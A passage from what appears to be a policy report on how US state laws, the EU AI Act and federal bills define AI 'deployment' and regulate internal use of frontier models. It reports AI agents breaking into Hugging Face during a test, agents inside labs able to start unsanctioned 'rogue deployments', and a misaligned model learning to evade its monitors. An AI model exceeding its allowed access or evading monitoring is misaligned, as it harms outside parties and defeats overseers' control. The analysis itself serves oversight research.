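The definition mattered because the bill barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through weapons of mass destruction or through a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The state could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

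A developer could have met this standard by restricting access. It could have argued that giving a model to forty vetted partners created a reasonable risk, even though a public launch would have created an unreasonable one. Staff use also counted as deployment, so a developer could not have avoided the standard by keeping the model in-house. If the risk from staff use was unreasonable, the developer would have had to make the model safer or stop using it, much as signatories must under the EU Code.

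Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the main changes, which replaced the compute-spending threshold with California's revenue threshold, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The old threshold of $100 million in compute spending would have covered a start-up that spent that much but had little revenue.

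The replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026) defines "deploy" exactly as California does. It drops the ban on unreasonable risk and the duty to install safeguards before deployment. Internal use now appears in the same framework clauses as in California, with slightly firmer wording. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a Californian one describes how the developer "approaches" it.

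New York's law still covers some models that a developer has not deployed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers that make their models available in New York, but the text is broader and covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model used only by staff in a Manhattan office is operating in the state. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, so internal use alone can require a filing. But the statement lists only the company's owners, addresses and contacts.

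The office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will enforce the law may issue rules to implement it. It could therefore set a numerical threshold for "extensively" or clarify who is a third party without waiting for the legislature.

### Illinois

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that legislators modelled much of it on the other two laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition of "deploy" but adds the word "researching" to the exclusion, which covers access mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model".

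The addition probably helps a university group that wants to study how a model reasons without rating its safety, but it does not help a drug company that wants to use the model for protein research, because the research has to be about the model.

Illinois's law has the same clauses on internal use as California's, including the phrase "extensively internally", but they take effect later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the disclosure statement is due in January 2027, while the duties to write a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. During 2027, Illinois will therefore not require developers to have a process for deciding on extensive internal use, though large developers also covered by California's law will already need one.

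MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found the definitions in the three laws nearly identical and reported that OpenAI had endorsed them as a basis for a de facto national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's Illinois analysis reaches a similar conclusion about a national standard, because companies will run their models both in these states and nationwide. If that is right, California's wording largely determines what deployment means for the leading American developers.

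| Law | Is staff use deployment? | Outside access that does not count as deployment | Ban on risky deployment | Maximum civil penalty for most violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | None | $1 million |
| New York, as passed in June 2025 | Yes, apart from development, evaluation and legal compliance | For developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, or legal compliance | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million, then $30 million |
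| New York, as amended in 2026 | No | As in California | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model | None | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Whether restriction can meet a legal standard

None of the three laws currently sets a maximum level of risk, so restricted access has no statutory standard to meet. The legislative findings in California and New York mention developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but the operative sections impose no such duty. Each developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, and the state can penalise a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework".

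Whether a restriction is legally binding therefore depends on what the developer wrote. Publicly launching a model above a certain threshold is a violation if the developer's framework commits it to limiting such models to vetted users, but not if the framework only lists vetted access as a measure the company may consider. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to limit access to Mythos Preview, so opening the model to everyone would not have broken the policy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is firmer because it rules out deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. California could in principle enforce that commitment against OpenAI, even though the legislature never enacted a similar rule.

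This gives developers a reason to promise less. They can also withdraw a promise, because the laws let them change their frameworks without approval if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could drop its vetting rule one week, open the model to all customers the next, and explain the change afterwards.

A restriction that a company adopts voluntarily still has some legal weight. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A large developer could face a penalty for telling the public that only approved partners could use a model when it knew that other people had gained access. The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that had not yet discovered the unauthorized access would not be penalized.

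### Partners, testers, affiliates, hosts and agencies

**Giving named partners access under contract** is deployment in all three states. Even if the contract allows only defensive security work, that work is still use, and the definition has no exception for customers the developer trusts.

A security firm might get early access to a model to measure how well it finds software flaws, and test it on the firm's own products. Whether this is deployment depends on the "primary purpose" of the access, meaning the developer's reason for making the model available. The contract is the natural place to look first, but what the firm does with the model is also evidence of that purpose. If the firm must deliver a report on the model's abilities, and the flaws it repairs are a side benefit, the access should not count as deployment. If the firm spends most of its time securing its products and sends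 the developer occasional comments, it is a user, so the access counts as deployment.

The exclusion applies only if the purpose of the access is to evaluate the model. It would not cover most Glasswing partners, because they used the model to evaluate other software, even though they shared what they learned. The purpose can also change over time. If the firm keeps its access after finishing the report, the developer has probably deployed the model from then on, so it would be sensible to put an end date on the testing agreement.

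**An affiliate company.** A developer might give an unreleased model to a sister company with 50,000 employees. The laws define "affiliate" but use the term only to add up revenue, and they don't define "third party". A regulator could argue that a separate corporation is a third party, and that legislators would have repeated "together with its affiliates" from the revenue provision if they had meant to treat the group as one company. The developer could answer that businesses don't ordinarily call a subsidiary a third party, and that it would be odd to treat the companies as separate for access when the laws combine their revenue.

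I think neither argument is decisive, but the developer's duties depend on which one is right. If the sister company is a third party, the developer must publish a transparency report. If it is not, the use is presumably internal and, with 50,000 people, surely extensive, so the framework's review applies and the public may learn nothing about the model.

**A cloud host that holds the weights.** Davis Wright Tremaine notes in its analysis of the New York law that companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers, so the host has no duties under the law. On a literal reading, the developer might still be deploying the model by handing over the weights, because hosting involves copying, one of the four purposes in the definition. But a host that stores the weights and runs them on the developer's instructions has not received the model for its own purposes. If the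 host sells access to its customers or uses the model itself, that is ordinary deployment. Either way, a large developer's framework has to explain how it protects unreleased weights.

If a government institute tests a model, the evaluation exclusion applies. If an agency uses the model for its daily work, the developer has probably deployed it. The New York and Illinois laws define "person" to mean only nongovernmental bodies, but that is a weak argument that an agency can't be a third party. The definition of "deploy" doesn't use the word "person", and the limit makes more sense as a way to keep governments from being regulated as developers.

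The laws treat federal agencies differently. They do not count lawful federal activity as a source of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If such a contract required secrecy about a model, the developer might not have to publish a transparency report. There is no such exception for state or foreign government agencies, although a developer could redact details to protect public safety or US national security. New York's 2025 text also exempted access given to comply with federal or state law, but the amended version does not.

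### The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would rely much more on government testing. The Department of Energy would run a programme to test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, including for loss of control and attempts to deceive their operators. Nobody could deploy such a system without taking part, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill has no revenue threshold.

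The bill defines deploying as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". That phrase could describe either the system or the people who get access. If it describes the system, letting a partner query a model on the developer's servers might not count as deploying it, because the model never leaves the developer's custody. The broader reading, that it describes the people, is more likely because the bill treats open-source release as only one example of deployment. Unlike the state laws, the bill has no exclusion for outside evaluators.

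A developer that used its model only internally would avoid the bill's ban, which covers external release, but would still have to take part in testing. The duty to participate begins when a company takes steps to start training a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The department could then request the code, training data and weights. The daily fine applies to refusal to participate as well as to unlawful deployment.

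A developer that participated in the tests would get a report on the risks and could then release the model without having to pass them. Restricting access would therefore not help a developer satisfy a risk standard under this bill either. However, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing, within 360 days. Senator Marsha Blackburn has included a title with similar headings in a broader draft, according to the table of contents from her office.

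### Federal preemption and new state bills

Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026. Under preemption, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. The main federal attempts so far, none of them a statute, have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts.

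A statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as implicitly preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC objected that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado replaced its act in May, before any court had ruled on the suits xAI and the Justice Department brought, so the suits set no precedent for the frontier laws.

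The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a more modest House proposal in June 2026. The proposal's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

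The definition of "deploy" in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) begins much like California's, with making a model available to a third party. Large developers would again have to publish frameworks, which would cover decisions about internal use as well as deployment (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit even the internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the state laws contains this power.

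As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The three state laws mostly cover those subjects. The bill's effect on those laws might depend on whether "new" means obligations that states adopt after the federal law or any obligation beyond the federal ones.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed a different approach called floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse.

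States are still writing frontier bills. Utah's HB 286 had the same compute and revenue thresholds as the three laws, and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the coming session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

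A federal floor could also affect how states define deployment. A state that returned to New York's 2025 wording, which counts use by staff, would have a good case that its law was more protective than a federal law limited to third parties. Trahan's outline leaves open who would decide whether it was.

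## Should internal use be regulated as deployment?

None of the three state laws counts use by a developer's own staff as deployment, and New York's legislators dropped the only text that would have. Some researchers disagree with this approach and want legal duties to begin when a company starts relying on a powerful model in-house, even if nobody outside the company ever gets access to it.

### The argument for covering internal use

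The argument for regulating internal use begins with developers' early access to their own models. Charlotte Stix and colleagues predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) that the most advanced AI systems would run first inside the companies that build them. Later that year, Acharya and Delaney estimated in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that this head start lasts months, and thought it could matter most in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Its length varies a good deal. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues contrast GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI with GPT-5, which outside testers had for only three weeks before its launch. They think the gap could widen again if companies decide that a model that speeds up research is too valuable to share with competitors.

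Staff also tend to use models with weaker safeguards than customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal models that can start training runs. Employees may be able to rewrite the instructions that shape a model's behaviour, or let one model direct several others with little supervision.

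Lawrence Chan argued in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that these conditions matter to people outside the company, because a powerful model can harm people who never use it if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or an agent pursues a goal nobody gave it. By contrast, crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys come before the sale because the main danger is to the buyer. Chan pointed out that governments require laboratories that study dangerous pathogens to take precautions long before any product exists.

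Outsiders are also unlikely to notice a problem with a model used only in-house. When a company releases a product, customers complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors look for its faults. Kwon and Casper note that internal use produces none of these signals, so a regulator depends on what the company chooses to disclose.

If all of this is right, duties that begin at release begin too late, but that doesn't mean internal use should carry the same duties as release. Chan asked for more limited measures: tests for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, better monitoring and security, published policies, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Kwon and Casper go further, arguing that comparable systems should face the same safety and security requirements whether they run inside or outside the company. Some release requirements don't work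 well for internal use, though. A filter that blocks strangers' requests for pathogen recipes does little to control an agent that can edit the company's training code. That agent needs limits on its permissions that a customer's chatbot doesn't.

### Three gaps in four sets of rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York laws, and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced systems. They found three gaps. It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use. The rules assess a model at set moments, although an internal model keeps changing. Regulators also cannot independently find out which internal models exist or what they can do.

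| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What happens when the model changes? | What can the regulator see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, once staff in the Union use a system built on the model | A new assessment after a material change, as judged by the provider | The safety framework and serious incidents; the Model Report only for models on the market |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" has no definition | Periodic summaries; the developer decides which changes to disclose | Summaries of risk assessments, without the data behind them |
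| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to the state | As in California | As in California, plus a register of developers |
| Federal bill | The duty to take part in testing does; the ban on deployment does not | Little, since the bill treats deployment as a single event | Code, data and weights on request, if it knows whom to ask |

Kwon and Casper illustrate the regulatory gap around changing models with the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily, connecting new tools and altering the work it does. By March the system's abilities may be quite different, but the company may have classed every change as too small to report. A summary eventually reaches the regulator under the state laws, but the regulator still can't check it. The EU's approach is better in principle because a change in the model can trigger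 a new assessment, but the provider again decides whether the change is big enough.

Unlike a released model, an internal model may have no launch date, because staff can move gradually from experimenting with it to relying on it every day. In that case, a rule that requires an assessment "before deployment" gives the company no clear deadline.

The visibility problem is worst in the federal bill. The department could demand almost anything from a developer, but only if it knew that the developer had a model worth asking about. The bill sets a daily fine for refusing to take part in testing, so Kwon and Casper go a little too far in concluding that it has no way to enforce its rules on systems used only internally. But the fine is of little use against a company the department has never heard of.

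Two claims in their account of the EU are in tension. They accept Pistillo's reading that building a model into an internal system that staff use places the model on the market. They also count the missing Model Report as a gap, because the Code requires that report only for models on the market. If Pistillo's reading is right, the Code requires the report for most internal models too, and the gap is much smaller. Otherwise, the gap in scope is much larger than they suggest.

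### The case against

Regulating internal use as deployment would slow research, including some safety research. A developer releases a major model a few times a year, but its staff may try out new variants every week. If each variant needed a report before anyone could use it, researchers who study misbehaving models in order to fix them would have to wait too. Kwon and Casper accept that broad rules could discourage useful experiments. Delaney and colleagues propose a lighter standard, under which a developer writes a new risk report only when it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model. OpenAI already uses a good deal of computing power to monitor its internal agents, so a careful company would bear part of the burden even without a law.

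A company could also avoid rules on internal use by moving that use to another jurisdiction. A European regulator can block a developer from selling a model in Europe, but that threat means little for a model with no customers, which the developer could switch off in its Dublin office and keep running in Texas. The best answer is to restrict a company's external releases until it shows that its internal use complies, a penalty Kwon and Casper consider. A company that wants to sell in Europe would then gain nothing by moving the internal model. The penalty would not deter a company that never plans to sell anything, though such a company might still need staff, investors and data centres in a jurisdiction that regulates internal use.

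The line between testing a model and using it is hard to draw. An agent that writes code for its own successor is doing research and regular work at the same time. If the exemption for research is too narrow, the rules will cover genuine experiments, but a broad exemption would let a company label all its internal use as research. Better drafting can reduce the number of disputed cases, but some will remain as long as the same system does both research and regular work.

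Disclosure also carries security risks. A full account of an internal model would describe its abilities, its monitoring and the weak points in both, which would be useful to a thief. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that a misaligned model might learn from published details how to evade its monitors, and that news of a rival shifting computing power to internal research could speed up the race between developers. They would publish only general summaries, delay the release of some facts, and give sensitive details to regulators or auditors through secure channels. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about insider threats in a confidential annex. Regulators in banking, nuclear power and medicine already handle secrets of this kind, so the problem is manageable, but a state office holding such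 annexes for several developers would need security strong enough to protect them.

In November METR reported, after seeing internal data, that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up. That may be a good reason not to publish the redacted pages, but it is a much weaker reason not to show them to a regulator in confidence.

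Regulators might not have the staff to use the reports they receive. People who can understand the tests and notice what a company left out are scarce and expensive. A summary that nobody can check may be worse than none if it leads officials to believe they have the matter under control. This objection is the hardest to answer by drafting the rules better. Illinois partly addresses it by requiring large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028, which shifts the need for qualified staff to the auditors.

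### Would strict release rules keep models private?

Some people who worry about the same dangers object to restricting public deployment. *Beware delaying public deployment* (AI Futures Notes, mid-2026) argues that holding a model back from the public can increase risk if the developer keeps using it in-house. The model's main danger, on this view, is that it will automate AI research and build a successor with the wrong goals. By the time that successor is ready for release, the decision that mattered has already been made. Meanwhile, the public, other researchers and most of government know less about what AI can do, and power concentrates in the few companies with the best models.

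The post lists the EU AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Anthropic's decision on Mythos among the safety measures that have delayed release or could do so. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, and says that sharing it with selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public launch.

This is a serious argument against regulating release alone, and it also supports regulating internal use. The post advises against delaying release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. Its preferred policy is for companies to release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for that research at all. Kwon and Casper warn that if oversight concentrates on release, the most capable systems may stay where oversight is weakest. The two sides disagree about which rule to change, and the answer depends on how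 dangerous the model would be in public hands. AI Futures Notes considered the catastrophic risk from models like Mythos quite low and accepted that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Someone who rates the danger of AI-assisted hacking higher will want stricter internal rules without quicker release.

The evidence that legislation keeps models private is thin. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a model, and preparing that report shouldn't take months. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos, and the federal government imposed the export controls on Fable by order.

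### What the events of 2026 support

The premise that staff get the best models first has held up well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace, apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration METR found becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. A regulator that saw only released models would therefore have misjudged the pace of progress.

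Internal use does not always have weaker safeguards than external deployment. OpenAI's monitoring had gaps before August, but the company now monitors every internal use of tools by its strongest model, and in some respects it observes its staff more closely than its customers. A law written on the assumption that internal use always has fewer safeguards would quickly go out of date, unlike one based on the safeguards actually in place.

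Internal use has already caused harm outside the company, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Earlier that year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR expected them to gain that ability within months.

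The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, however, and were dangerous because of what they could reach from inside it. Most proposals to regulate internal use exempt testing, or apply only once staff rely on a model for real work, so a law modelled on them might not have applied. The incident is strong evidence that duties at release come too late, and it suggests that duties at "internal deployment" can too.

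A duty to report would not have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI discovered its agents' part in it only after the attack had ended. Companies can report only what they notice, which is a reason to prioritize a duty to monitor over a duty to report.

### Definitions, registers and inspectors

If legislators do cover internal use, they have to decide what counts. Charnock and colleagues would base this on the tasks a model does rather than the number of staff who use it. They focus on "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core systems. This would include a model already on sale if it did such work in-house, but not an unreleased model used only to draft press releases.

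Kwon and Casper discuss a similar test based on whether the company relies on the system for consequential work, whether the system can access sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. They compare it with a mechanical threshold, such as the total computing power a company has used to run the model. The first approach tracks the danger more closely but depends on the company describing its use honestly. The threshold is easier for an outsider to check, though it could cover a harmless chatbot with many users and miss a dangerous agent that runs briefly. Regulators could combine the two, using computing power to determine which models are reported to them and permissions to determine which safeguards those models need. For the July agents, the useful part would have been a rule about what a model can access, applied to tests as well as everyday work.

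A register would address the most basic gap: regulators don't know which internal models exist. New York's register lists companies but, as Kwon and Casper point out, not the models they run. Legislators could extend it to each internal model above a size threshold, with the date staff first used it and a broad description of its permissions. These entries would take little effort to file and have little value to a thief, although competitors might like to know that a large new model exists. The register would let officials use powers to request information that otherwise go unused, but it wouldn't show whether any listed model was safe.

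On-site inspectors would learn much more. Kwon and Casper cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work at nuclear plants and see monitoring data in real time. The comparison is attractive because those inspectors can see what is happening long before an accident. But they can also check readings against limits in the plant's licence, while AI developers still choose their own thresholds. Until legislators set some limits, an inspector at an AI developer could tell the government what was happening but would have little ground for ordering the developer to stop.

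### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic said evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. These voluntary pledges are the closest thing so far to on-site inspectors.

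Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money, and it acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are still unsettled.

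METR has also placed six researchers at Anthropic. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners, but in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize it. He said large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expected the six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that comes with employee-level access. The staffing objection therefore applies to a voluntary scheme as much as to a government office.

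METR's spring assessment shows how far an evaluator's independence depends on the terms it agrees with companies. METR could publish its industry report without the companies' approval, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn silently before it approved the use of its information, and the companies could redact what they had shared. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced some of its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. An inspector with legal powers would have less reason to worry about losing access.

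Employees need to be able to speak to evaluators too. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this, and the public facts don't settle it. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, evaluators will learn less from staff than their access suggests, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

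Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued after the summer's incidents that voluntary reports were not enough, and called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal use. Embedded evaluators could provide much of that visibility if the law guaranteed their access and protected the people who talk to them. A developer can now end the arrangement when its evaluators become inconvenient, which is when the public would most want them there.

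## What must be reported at each stage of access

A developer can end its arrangement with embedded evaluators, but it must still file the reports the law requires. What it must report depends largely on who can use the model. A hypothetical model, Heron, illustrates how these duties build up. Its developer had more than $500 million in revenue last year, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and has offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago but none in Europe. It trained Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations, enough for all three state laws to apply. Staff start using the model on 1 February 2027. Outside evaluators get access on 1 April, forty partner companies (one of them in Munich) on 1 June, and the public on 1 September.

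### Internal use, from 1 February

The developer must file its disclosure statement in New York or Illinois, and pay its share of the regulator's costs there, before its staff can use Heron in that state. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement goes to the new office in the Department of Financial Services and is valid for two years. Illinois requires a new one every year. Both states publish a list of the companies that have filed, but the lists would not show that Heron exists.

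The developer must also publish, on its website, a safety framework that covers Heron. California already requires this, New York will from January 2027, and Illinois will from January 2028. The framework describes the developer's general approach, so it doesn't have to mention Heron either.

State officials first learn about the model itself from a risk summary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and explain in writing. If Heron's developer files at the end of each quarter, officials could first read about the model on 31 March, two months after staff began using it.

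New York and Illinois require the same summaries, but in New York the regulator must agree to any schedule other than the quarterly one. The Illinois law also mentions the agency's agreement, but it is unclear whether the agency must approve the schedule or only later updates to it. None of the three laws specifies how long a summary must be or how often a developer must carry out assessments. A developer that assessed Heron in January and never again could meet the duty with one short document, unless its own framework required more.

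All three states exempt these summaries from their public records laws, so the public does not see them. New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error, because it refers to reports under section 1421 of the Act, while the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. Someone could use that error to argue for disclosure, but the office must still take reasonable precautions to protect the reports.

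The EU's AI Office may learn of Heron several months before the states do. Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the EU's compute threshold, or of knowing that it will. The threshold is a twentieth of the computing power used for Heron, so the notice is due early in training. Under the Code, a signatory must then confirm its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market (Samwald and colleagues). If Heron's developer notified the Commission on 1 October 2026, it had until 29 October to confirm its framework and another five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. A developer that already has a framework for earlier models must send only the updates, also within five business days.

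This framework gives officials more information than the published version has to include. For each systemic risk with tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions. The AI Office can therefore get a forecast of dangerous capabilities before the model is built, though a range as wide as "between one and four years" would be of little use for planning.

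The Code does not require a Model Report at this stage, and the developer doesn't have to send anyone the results of its lighter tests. If a company kept Heron in-house for two years, the AI Office could have the company's framework and forecast but no account of Heron's risks.

### Outside evaluators, from 1 April

The developer does not have to file a new report when evaluators start work. The state laws do not count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment, and testing alone probably does not place a model on the EU market. The quarterly summaries concern internal use, so they leave out evaluators too. Suppose the developer gives an evaluator a version of Heron with its filters removed, and the evaluator stores it on badly protected servers. Neither the summaries nor a transparency report would cover that risk, so officials might not learn of it until something went wrong.

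The tests do appear in later documents. A large developer's transparency report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to include their findings unless they formed part of the developer's own risk assessment. The Code is stricter. It requires the Model Report to include any available reports from independent external evaluators. A critical report on Heron would therefore reach the AI Office in June but might never reach readers in California.

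### Forty partners, from 1 June

Most of the paperwork is due on 1 June, although only forty companies get the model. Giving them access counts as deploying Heron under all three state laws, and giving the Munich company access counts as placing it on the EU market.

By the day it deploys a model, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role evaluators played in them and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card containing all this meets the requirement. In Illinois, the summaries must also be machine-readable.

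The public can read this report but cannot use the model. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It doesn't have to name the partners, so readers would learn that access is restricted but not necessarily who has it.

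Law firms disagree about when Illinois's transparency duty begins. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028 as the start date. Davis Wright Tremaine lists only the framework and audit duties as starting then. The law's text supports Davis Wright Tremaine's list, because the clauses on frameworks and audits contain the 2028 date and the clause on transparency reports has no date. The 2028 date also has some support, because a transparency report has to summarise assessments made under a framework, and Illinois does not require a framework until then. The start date makes little practical difference to Heron's developer, which must publish the same information for California anyway.

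The EU duties are heavier. The developer must complete a full risk assessment before 1 June and give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places Heron on the market. If the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, here until 22 June. It must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The partners could have used Heron for three weeks before officials saw the full report.

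The public gets much less information from the Code than from the state laws. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive details. The AI Act separately requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, even if the provider has few customers.

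### General release, on 1 September

Opening Heron to the public creates almost no new duties under the state laws, even though it adds millions of users. The developer published its transparency report in June and must publish another only when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Each large developer decides in its own framework how much modification counts as substantial.

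That leaves room for argument if the public and partner versions differ. Heron's partners might have a version that answers questions about software exploits, while the public version refuses them. The developer could say it added a filter and left the model unchanged. Still, leaving the June report in place would be risky if it described Heron as available only to approved companies, because developers are not allowed to make misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

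The Code covers this step better, because it also requires an updated Model Report when a change in use undermines the reasons for accepting the risk. Reasons that relied on vetting forty partners could hardly justify a public launch, so the developer would have to reassess Heron and finish the update before opening access. After confirming an update, the developer has five business days to send it to the AI Office. While Heron remains among its most capable models on the market, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The first would be due by 1 December.

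| Stage | Owed under the state laws | Owed under the AI Act and the Code | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, 1 February | Disclosure statement in New York and Illinois; published framework in California and New York; risk summaries every three months | Notice that the model passes the compute threshold; unredacted framework within five business days of confirmation | The frameworks, and a list of registered companies |
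| Outside evaluators, 1 April | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Forty partners, 1 June | Transparency report by the day access starts | Full risk assessment before that day; Model Report by that day, or by 22 June with an interim report | The transparency report, a summary of the training content, and a summary of the Model Report if necessary |
| General release, 1 September | A new transparency report only if the developer has substantially modified the model | Updated Model Report before release if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | A revised summary, if necessary |
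| From January 2028 | Annual independent audit in Illinois | Model Report updates at least every six months for leading models | The audit report with redactions, and a summary of it |

### Illinois's auditors

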